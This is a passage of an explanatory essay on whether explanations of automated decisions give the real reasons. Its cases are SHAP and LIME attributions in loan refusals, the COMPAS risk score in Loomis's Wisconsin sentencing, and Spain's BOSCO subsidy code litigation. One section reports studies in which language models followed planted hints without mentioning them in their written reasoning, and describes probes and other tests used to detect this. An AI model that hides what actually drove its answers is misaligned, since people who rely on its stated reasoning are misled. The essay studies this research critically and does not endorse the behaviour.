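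Their theorem concerns the importance of inputs to a model as a whole, not the reasons for one refusal. In a refusal letter, an average over models the lender never used also might not describe the particular model it used to reject the applicant.

### What an applicant can infer from a contribution

Applicants may want to use a list of contributions to work out what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail badly. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose contributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which, when the inputs don't interact, gives each input the contribution it would have had on its own.

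With such a method, an input's contribution depends partly on how the model treats people very different from the applicant. Someone could change how a flexible model treats those people, keep its behaviour the same for everyone like her, and so give her income any contribution they chose. The same contribution could therefore come from a model in which earning more would help her or from one in which it would hurt. Unless she knows more about the model, she can't be sure of telling which is true any better than by guessing.

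The theorem applies to neural networks but not to linear models such as the loan formula. Bilodeau and colleagues tested some neural networks on eight real datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing on almost all of the tasks, while LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. By their calculation, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a suitably smooth model responds to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A lender or an auditor could do this easily, but an applicant who has only a letter could not.

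### The lender's freedom to choose

Developers debugging their own program want to find its faults, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer that the applicant doesn't find them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this difference makes methods such as LIME and SHAP unsuitable for enforcing people's rights, however useful they are to developers. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the type of model and often the people it compares the applicant with, and each choice can change the stated reason.

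Researchers found that a single person in a German credit dataset could have more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. They also fitted two types of model to the same medical data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even when they agreed, the explanation method SHAP could give different reasons for each model's prediction. Researchers have also shown that someone who controls a model can engineer its explanations to mislead.

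Bordt and colleagues think a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank isn't necessarily hiding one. But it can choose the most convenient of several defensible statements without lying, which makes a self-serving explanation harder to challenge. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 paper, found that even an examiner with extensive access may be unable to tell deliberate selection from ordinary variation. It recommends setting rules in advance for how organisations generate and report explanations. For a lender that uses SHAP, such rules could fix the baseline, the version of the method and the number of runs before anyone applies.

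Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but the explanations still matter because the applicant has to decide from her letter whether to dispute an entry, pay off a debt or give up. Somebody needs to check that the letter doesn't mislead her.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

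Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender could have such a model recommend a decision on an application, then keep the steps as the reasons for that decision. Because the steps come before the answer, they look more like a record of how the model reached it than a LIME or SHAP explanation does. The model also bases each new word on the text it has already written, so the steps can affect the answer. But other influences can affect it too, and they may not appear in the steps.

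Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that favours one answer. The hint might be a remark that an expert prefers option C, or a set of worked examples in which the answer is always A. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written steps mention it. A model that switched on 40 questions and mentioned the hint on 10 of them would score 25%.

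Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that when planted cues influenced models' answers, the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran hint tests on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study of chains of thought, the models in those tests disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. The study also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. Companies have since replaced the models in these early studies, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

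The hint test works because the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer. It can't show whether the model left out anything else. A model that always mentioned an expert's remark might still fail to mention that an applicant's nationality affected its answer. An examiner could test for this with pairs of applications that differ only in nationality. If the recommendation changed and the written steps never mentioned nationality, the stated reasons would be incomplete at best.

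Other tests change the written steps to see whether they matter. Lanham and colleagues (2023) made models answer early or removed some steps. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors into the steps and measures their effect on what the model writes next. It concludes that the steps' importance depends on the difficulty of the task. One explanation may be that a model can solve easy problems without written working. If so, the reasoning about a routine loan application might reveal less than reasoning about a hard one.

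Researchers can also alter the model instead of the text, by making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step and checking whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares this approach with tests that alter the text, and finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric. A lender that relied on one kind of test could miss problems that the other would reveal. According to the paper, tests in which researchers know what actually influenced the answer are also tied to particular tasks, so a good score on exam questions may not carry over to credit files.

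Some of the newest measurements use a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) with probes, which are small programs that predict something from that activity. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning steps could predict whether it would use a planted hint. This probe was as accurate as a second language model that had read all the steps, and a probe applied after the steps was more accurate. The results suggest that someone who reads only the written reasoning misses information that the model contains, though they don't prove that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

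A probe can find only what its makers trained it to find. A tool that translated the activity into ordinary text might reveal influences that nobody thought to look for. But such a translation in a lender's refusal letter would be another post hoc explanation, and someone would have to test its faithfulness too.

### The comparison with human reasons

People also make up reasons after the fact, as Lipton suspected loan officers do, and nobody can inspect an officer's brain to check. So it may seem unreasonable to reject a program's reasons because they don't match its internal workings.

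The comparison is a good argument against assuming that human reasons are faithful, but it doesn't make the program's reasons more accurate. It also overlooks that a lender can rerun its model with one detail changed, whereas an officer can't decide the same case again as if she had never seen it. If the lender could easily have discovered that its letters were misleading, it has less excuse for sending them. Scale matters too, since one model may generate the letters for every branch and repeat the same omission in all of them.

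A better reply is that a reason can justify a decision without having caused it, much as American courts test an agency's stated reasons and not its officials' motives. A missed payment may be a good ground for refusing a loan even if the network's output depended on something else. But the lender should then say that the missed payment justifies the refusal, not that it caused it. The lender must also apply the same standard to other applicants. If it lent to many people with the same income and a missed payment, it still has to explain why it turned this one down. An examiner could check for such inconsistency in the lender's records, whether a person or a program made the decisions.

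### Telling a faithful reason from a plausible one

Reading an explanation carefully is not enough to know whether it gives the real reason. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on correct diagnoses from a breast cancer dataset and another on random ones, and the SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a 2025 mathematical paper, notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation can contain no information. For example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant that its model refuses anyone with exactly the same details.

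An examiner who can run the model should start by changing the stated reason. In the loan example, the applicant gets the loan when the missed payment is removed, so the missed payment did make the difference. The examiner should then restore it and change details that the letter didn't mention, such as sex or postcode. If one of those changes reverses the decision, the letter left out a factor that affected it.

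These tests can conflict when an applicant has more than one problem. Suppose someone has an income of €20,000 and two missed payments, and the lender's letter mentions only her income. Researchers call an explanation sufficient if the stated reason would produce the same decision by itself. This one is sufficient, because even with a clean record she would score only 40 and be refused. An explanation is comprehensive if the decision depends on the reasons it states. This one isn't, because with an income of €45,000 she would score 30 and still be refused. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine which measure to use. An applicant who wants to qualify next year needs a comprehensive explanation, because otherwise she might find a better-paid job, apply again and get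 another refusal.

The examiner should also run the explanation method several times. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary instead of treating one run as the explanation. A lender could go further and give a reason in its letters only if that reason appears in nearly every run. For a language model, the examiner can combine planted hints with matched pairs of applications. The examiner can also delete or alter the model's written steps to see whether the recommendation changes.

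The examiner could also test whether the reasons help people predict what the model will do. One group would see a hundred past decisions with the lender's reasons, another would see the same decisions without them, and both would predict the next hundred. If the group given reasons doesn't predict better, the reasons probably contain little information about how the lender decides.

An applicant who has only the lender's letter can't run any of these tests, so even if she did miss a payment, she can't find out whether the lender refused her for that reason.

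## A secret risk score in an American court

Eric Loomis was facing prison and couldn't test the risk score in his court file. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included results from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to predict who will reoffend.

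The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how COMPAS scores were used in Loomis's sentencing. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

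### What Loomis could check

Northpointe kept the way COMPAS weighs information a trade secret. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the judge had violated his constitutional right to due process, or fair legal procedure. He said that he couldn't check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him, that COMPAS assessed him by the behaviour of a group, and that it took his sex into account. On the first point he relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case about a man a judge had sentenced to death partly on information he had no chance to deny or explain.

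In July 2016 the state supreme court ruled unanimously against Loomis. It thought his case differed from Gardner's because Loomis and the judge had seen the same COMPAS report. The report listed 21 questions with the answers on file, such as 12 earlier arrests, and Loomis could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

This let Loomis check facts about himself but not find out how much each one counted, much like a refused borrower who gets a short list of reasons. He may not have seen all the relevant facts. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, reports that COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, though a given score may not depend on all of them. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing judge didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin,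 New York or California.

Secrecy also left the justices unsure how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis thought that COMPAS might count being a man as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women identically and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, because Northpointe would not disclose the method. The court did not establish how COMPAS took sex into account, but decided that doing so was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate.

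The ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor can a score be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge in writing that:

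1. Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
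5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The developer of COMPAS had said that he didn't design it for sentencing, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much. If COMPAS gives a black defendant an 8, the judge can't tell from the third warning whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. The warnings don't help the defendant check the score either. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

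Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, without comment, Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the program's history and accuracy.

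The justices also accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged that sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. So the score may not have changed Loomis's sentence, but at sentencing the judge had given it as one of his reasons for ruling out probation.

### What outsiders learned from the results

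Two months before the ruling, reporters at ProPublica showed that outsiders could test the scores without the formula. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), Larson, Mattu and colleagues used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They matched those scored before trial with criminal records and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years. This method, called an outcome audit, compares a system's predictions with what later happened.

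The reporters treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that someone would reoffend. The table gives their results for general reoffending, with the last row calculated from their counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
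| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, relying on the kind of comparison in the third row, which suggests that a medium or high score means much the same whatever a defendant's race.

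Both sides could point to correct figures because their measures of fairness conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a program rates two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second will reoffend. In each group it flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people, so it must flag 500 in all. The other 200 are false alarms, which is 40% of the 500 people who won't reoffend. In the second group it correctly flags 240 people and flags 400 in all, so the 160 false alarms are only 27% of the 600 who won't reoffend. More generally,

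false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If p differs between two groups, a program that makes any false alarms can't give them the same v, the same m and the same false alarm rate. A defendant who would stay out of trouble has reason to care most about the false alarm rate, while a judge deciding how to read a score may care more about v. Publishing the formula wouldn't settle which of them is right.

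Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had made an important mistake in processing the audit's data. They applied a two-year cutoff to people who hadn't reoffended but not to those who had, so they kept too many reoffenders. This inflated the last two rows of the table but can't have affected the first, which covers only people who did not reoffend. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica, unlike Northpointe, had published its data and calculations.

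ProPublica's attempt to explain the scores was less successful. Its reporters fitted a statistical model to them and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex whose criminal records and later reoffending were similar. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this explanation was constructed after the fact and may not reflect how COMPAS calculates its scores. COMPAS seems to use age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model assumed. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, what appeared in the model as an effect of race could have been an effect of age. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which Rudin co-wrote, reconstructs parts of the formula from public data and also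 contradicts some of ProPublica's claims about what it contains.

Outsiders could therefore measure who bore the errors but couldn't tell what in the formula caused them. The first two rows of ProPublica's table resemble the error profiles that Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to publish.

Rudin also worries about mistakes that an outcome audit would miss. If staff mistype 1% of answers and each assessment needs 130 answers, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. A defendant might spot a wrong answer but couldn't tell whether it had changed his score.

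### A rule that anyone can read

Rudin thinks courts shouldn't use such programs when a simpler one would work as well. She distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that are merely secret. COMPAS seems to be the second kind. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if Northpointe released it.

Her main argument is that an explanation of a complicated black box can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced all the model's calculations would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. The attribution methods that lenders use have the same weakness. An interpretable model avoids it because the model itself serves as the explanation.

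Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must make many more mistakes. She says simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and number of arrests. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to correct problems in the data.

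For reoffending, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested her view on ProPublica's data. Rudin was one of the researchers. Their program looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the price of complexity. At the value of 0.005 that they used, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least half a percentage point. The program also proves that no other list built from the same conditions would do better on the data used to create it. One list it produced reads:

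1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on cases that weren't used to create them, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a difference too small to matter. The researchers also tried eight other algorithms, some much more complicated, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

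Dressel and Farid (2018) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 real defendants each and predict who would reoffend. They also found that a formula with only two inputs predicted almost as well as COMPAS. The table compares these results with the rule lists. The studies drew different samples from the Broward County data, so small differences between rows mean little.

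| Method | What it uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody will reoffend | Nothing | 55% |
| People recruited online | A short description of the defendant | 62% |
| COMPAS | Up to 137 questions | 65% to 66% |
| Short rule lists | Age, sex and prior offences | 66.5% |

COMPAS improves on the crudest guess by only about ten percentage points, and the rule list does the same with information that a clerk could look up in a minute. Algorithms can still be better than people at predicting recidivism. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with similar results, then found that algorithms outperformed people on three other data sets.

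Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this with the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Courts would then at least have known that they were paying for a secret formula when a free one performed as well. She thinks companies have little reason to point this out, because they can't charge much for a model that consists of three rules and a default.

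### Objections to Rudin's proposal

Short rules may lose accuracy on other tasks. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) tested a fairness-adjusted version of the rule-list program on census data about people's incomes. The program was right 77.7% of the time, against 85.2% for the best competing method. If a bank lost that much accuracy, it would wrongly refuse many applicants or make many more bad loans. The paper's own method, which also produces readable rules, reached 82.5%, so much of the loss came from the particular kind of rule, not from the requirement that people can read it. On the reoffending data, the paper's method was the most accurate of those compared, at 67.6%.

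Simple and complicated models may also have tied in Broward County because of the nature of reoffending rather than the models themselves. If chance largely determines who gets arrested again, no method can do much better than 66%, however complicated it is. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have brought large gains for images, where interpretability is also harder to define. She argues that designers can still build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes task that needs a complete black box.

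A more serious objection is that people can understand a rule and still have no justification for it. The list above predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 30-year-old man with three prior offences. The list counts the 19-year-old's youth against him, although a judge may think it makes him less to blame. The list predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Another problem is that the list predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do.

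Angelino and colleagues' rule lists also showed much the same racial gap in errors as COMPAS. Race wasn't among the inputs, but the black defendants in the data tended to be younger than the white defendants and had more offences on record, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. The researchers say the rules only predict and can't be used to make policy, partly because they ignore how harmful each kind of mistake is. They add that it is much easier to debate whether a model is fair when everyone can see it. That is a good reason to prefer the rule lists to COMPAS, but the court would still need an argument for letting either influence a sentence.

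### Verifying a rule without publishing it

Some organisations have a good reason for secrecy. Tax authorities, for example, can't publish exactly how they choose returns to audit without helping people who cheat. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose that such organisations instead prove that they apply one rule, fixed in advance, to everybody. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity.

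The proof relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A program combines a file with a secret key and produces a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and it is practically impossible to find a different file and key that match it. An agency that publishes the string has therefore committed itself to the file without revealing it. If Wisconsin used this method for risk scores, it would work as follows:

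1. Before scoring anyone, the state writes its rule as a program and publishes a commitment to it, A, with a reliable date.
2. When it scores a defendant, it publishes a commitment to his data, B, and another to his score, C.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the score in C. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces anyone who checks it that the statement is true, without revealing the rule, the data or the score.
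4. Anyone can check the proof with a computer. Because every defendant's proof refers to the same A, the state can't have used a harsher rule for some of them.
5. If a defendant appeals, a court can order the state to hand over the rule, the data and the keys, and can check that they match the published commitments. If the state has lost them or refuses, the court can assume the worst.

In the loan example, the managers would have had to publish a new commitment when they raised the lender's threshold from 35 to 50. An applicant refused in the spring would learn that the rule had changed since the winter, but not how.

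An organisation can also prove particular facts about a secret rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different. A similar proof could have helped settle the dispute between Loomis and the state about the role of sex in the risk score, without Northpointe revealing any of its weights.

The method can't show that a rule is lawful, sensible or fair. If the state committed itself to adding two points for every defendant with red hair, it could prove that it had done so consistently. The proof also doesn't show that the data are correct. If a clerk typed 12 arrests instead of 2, the proof would confirm that the state had calculated the score correctly from 12. Even with the proof, the defendant wouldn't know why he scored 8. The proof covers only the program, so a judge could give the score great weight in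 one case and ignore it in the next.

The computation such proofs require is a further problem, and organisations need to plan for the proofs when they design a system. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers who extended the idea to the training of models said they still needed to reduce the computation and go beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. The amount of computation matters less for a points score like COMPAS than for a large neural network.

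The case for keeping a sentencing score secret is weak. A defendant can't change his past arrests to lower his score, so Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming are mostly not met. The remaining reason for secrecy is Northpointe's commercial interest, and the rule lists suggest that the secret formula added nothing to accuracy.

### Secrecy, complexity and missing reasons

Courts still have to choose between these remedies, and the right one depends on what went wrong in cases like Loomis's. *Algorithmic fairness*, an article from August 2025, reports that judges and parole boards had relied increasingly on predictions of reoffending over the previous decade.

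Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, deliberate secrecy fits COMPAS best, since COMPAS resembles the loan formula in the safe more than a neural network. Complexity probably caused little of the harm. A defence lawyer and a statistician could probably have worked out from the formula why Loomis scored high. Northpointe could have shown them the formula, which would have been more direct than a post hoc explanation.

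The lack of reasons was a bigger part of the problem. The judge gave reasons for the sentence, but nobody gave Loomis reasons for the score or explained why a prediction about people like him should count against probation. Even so, a letter of reasons wouldn't have been enough. He might have learned from it that his score was high because he had 12 earlier arrests and had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. But he still wouldn't have known whether COMPAS weighted those facts sensibly, how it used his sex, or how often it was wrong about people like him.

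Secrecy did the most damage because it kept everyone from finding these things out. Loomis couldn't challenge the weights, the sentencing judge couldn't tell how far to trust the score, and the supreme court had to rule on a method that neither side could describe. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues that a legitimate system must give people a meaningful ability to exercise distrust, which Loomis largely lacked.

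Disclosing the formula would not have prevented every mistake in the case. The background report already said in plain English that the scores weren't meant to decide whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor relied on them anyway, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

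## The source code of a Spanish electricity subsidy

Loomis never learned how COMPAS calculated his scores, but in Spain a civic group has won a court order for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills. In 2018 the discount was 25% or 40%, according to CNMC (2018), Spain's markets regulator. The group, Civio, monitors public institutions with a team of journalists, programmers and a lawyer. It asked for the code in September 2018, and Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, ruled in its favour seven years later.

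### How BOSCO decides

People apply for the discount through their electricity company. According to the Tribunal Supremo's judgment, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the company enters the applicant's details into BOSCO, which checks them against government databases and shows whether she meets the requirements for the ordinary discount or the larger one. The check lets the company apply the discount without seeing her tax records, and the company must follow the result. But BOSCO doesn't give reasons for a refusal unless it couldn't complete the check, and the applicant has no other way to get them.

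Under the regulations, a household can qualify for the discount in two main ways. A household qualifies if its income is below a limit, which can rise with the number of members and with circumstances such as disability. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people who receive the minimum state pension for retirement or permanent disability. Receiving a widow's pension does not qualify someone in this way, so a widow normally has to qualify through her income.

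### A widow and a large family

Civio became suspicious after dozens of calls from people who had wrongly been turned down, as it recounts in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). It knew the rules well because it had worked with the regulator to build an app that told people whether they qualified. It later told the Tribunal Supremo that BOSCO denied the discount to widows and asked large families for consent that the regulations didn't require.

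Suppose a widow lives alone on a small pension. Her type of pension doesn't qualify her automatically under the regulations, but her income is below the limit for one person, so she should get the discount. If BOSCO makes the error that Civio described, it reports that she doesn't meet the requirements, and the company refuses her. The court did not identify the faulty instruction, but a check that rejects anyone with the wrong type of pension before comparing their income with the limit would have this effect.

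La Marea (2018) reported that Civio also wanted the government to change the requirements themselves, because they excluded some widows. BOSCO applies the rules correctly when it rejects a widow whose income is slightly over the limit, even if a retired neighbour with the same income gets the discount. The refusal is not caused by a programming error, because the unequal treatment is in the regulations.

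The large-family error is easier to trace. Suppose a mother of three applies for the ordinary discount. Her family's official large-family status is enough to qualify, whatever its income. A ministerial order normally requires signed consent from every legally capable household member over 14, but large families need it only for the larger discount. According to Civio, BOSCO asked for consent anyway. If the mother's adult son refused to sign, he could hold up a discount that didn't legally require his consent.

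The first court thought these allegations were unfounded. According to the court, when BOSCO lacked data, it reported that it couldn't make the calculation, and the applicant could then send documents. This explanation doesn't show why a large family should need to consent. It also fits poorly with the ministerial order, which, as the Tribunal Supremo later quoted it, requires the company to reject the application if BOSCO can't complete the check. The Tribunal Supremo treated the errors as Civio's allegations and did not rule on whether they had occurred. Civio says it worked with the authorities to reduce the problems it had found.

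Nobody has established how many people lost money because of BOSCO. By 2019, only 1.1 million of a potential 5.5 million people were getting the discount, though the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed BOSCO, but also the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals.

### From the first request to the Tribunal Supremo

Civio had asked the Ministry for the Ecological Transition for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code, along with anything else that showed how it worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews refused requests for public information. The council and three courts then ruled as follows:

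| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Transparency council | The ministry must release the specification and test results, but copyright protects the code |
| December 2021 | Central administrative court | The code stays secret because of copyright and security |
| April 2024 | National High Court | The code stays secret for the same reasons |
| September 2025 | Tribunal Supremo | The ministry must give Civio the code |

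The council's decision was more useful to Civio than it looks. The ministry handed over a "functional analysis", which describes what BOSCO does and how, and test cases, which list the situations an applicant may be in and how BOSCO should respond to each. Civio says it discovered from these documents that BOSCO was turning down eligible people. It therefore found the known errors without the source code, by combining applicants' complaints with a partial disclosure of the process. It wanted the code to find out whether there were more errors.

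### The government's objections

The government argued that it owned the copyright in BOSCO and that anyone with the code could copy the program. The Tribunal Supremo agreed that the state held the copyright, which Civio conceded at the hearing. But Spain's transparency law allows officials to withhold information only when this is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the court thought the risk of unauthorised copying alone was not enough. Copyright exists largely to reward creators and help them recover their investment. That purpose carries little weight when a ministry has built a program because it was legally required to, and isn't trying to sell it. The court added that the ministry could reduce the risk by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or requiring it to keep the code confidential.

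This reasoning would help someone like Loomis much less, because Northpointe could say that disclosure would cost it business.

The government's other main objection was security. The official whose unit ran BOSCO warned that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw nobody else knew about and break in undetected. The attacker might then read records of applicants' disabilities or of domestic violence against them, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, wrote that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

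The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried risks, but it could consider whether those risks justified secrecy. It faulted the lower courts for never weighing the risks against the public's interest in the code. The centre's warning applied to every program, so if it justified a refusal, nobody could obtain source code from the state. The code also contained no applicants' data. And the government had itself called BOSCO a merely auxiliary tool, which made it harder to argue that releasing the code would endanger public security.

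The court also thought that openness could make software safer, because officials would take more care and independent experts could report flaws. It noted that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. But the court presented this benefit only as a possibility, as the government had done with the danger of publishing the code. The ruling shows that the government had not justified secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing code is generally safe.

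The lower courts also reasoned that applicants didn't need the code, because the regulations determine who is entitled to the discount and BOSCO only applies them. In their view, anyone who disagrees with a refusal can appeal and prove that she meets the requirements. That is true of someone who knows the income rule and has time to pursue a complaint. But the Tribunal Supremo replied that it is hard to contest an unexplained refusal effectively, and that an automated error has a "multiplier effect". Unlike a clerk's misreading of one file, a faulty instruction in the program affects every applicant in the same position, including those who never appeal.

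### What the court said about democracy

The Tribunal Supremo connected these answers to a broader idea it called "digital democracy". It held that public bodies that use algorithms to make decisions affecting citizens must explain how the algorithms work in a way people can understand, so that they can monitor the administration and take part in it. The court considered this especially important because Spain had no independent authority that checked whether such programs worked properly.

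It also held that the ministry's functional explanation was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether BOSCO followed the regulations. A specification describes what programmers meant to build, so it does not show errors in the code. If it says a household qualifies with an income *up to* the limit, but a programmer writes *below* the limit, a household exactly on the limit loses its discount.

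Spanish law requires public bodies to give reasons for many of their decisions, including automated ones. The court observed that the reasoning behind an automated decision is in the parameters written into the code. Disclosing the process of a program like BOSCO therefore also discloses its grounds for refusing people, but not why the government thought a widow's pension shouldn't count.

Civio (2025) describes the ruling as applying to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens, but the court's wording is more cautious. It said that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and it relied heavily on BOSCO's role in granting a social right to people in need. It also rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was in effect a regulation or an official decision and so had no copyright protection. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026),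 an article on the case, argues that public algorithms should meet the same standards of transparency as regulations because, like regulations, they settle decisions in advance. On that view, the state would have to publish such code routinely, and nobody would need to litigate for seven years to see it.

### What Civio has published since

In November 2025 Civio published an English translation of the judgment. Civio's case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, also has the functional analysis, the test cases and many of the court papers. As of August 2026, it listed neither the source code nor any findings from it. The judgment established a right to inspect the code, but no error that only the code could reveal is publicly known yet.

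The delay may also limit what an inspection can show. In 2018, Civio asked for the version then in use. The government has since modified the discount, though Rodríguez (2026), in *El bono social en energía*, notes that the basic structure dates from 2017. If the ministry hands over only the current code, Civio can check how BOSCO treats widows now but perhaps not why it refused them in 2018. The code also would not show whether the tax agency had the correct income on record for a particular widow.

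### Whether a letter of reasons would have been enough

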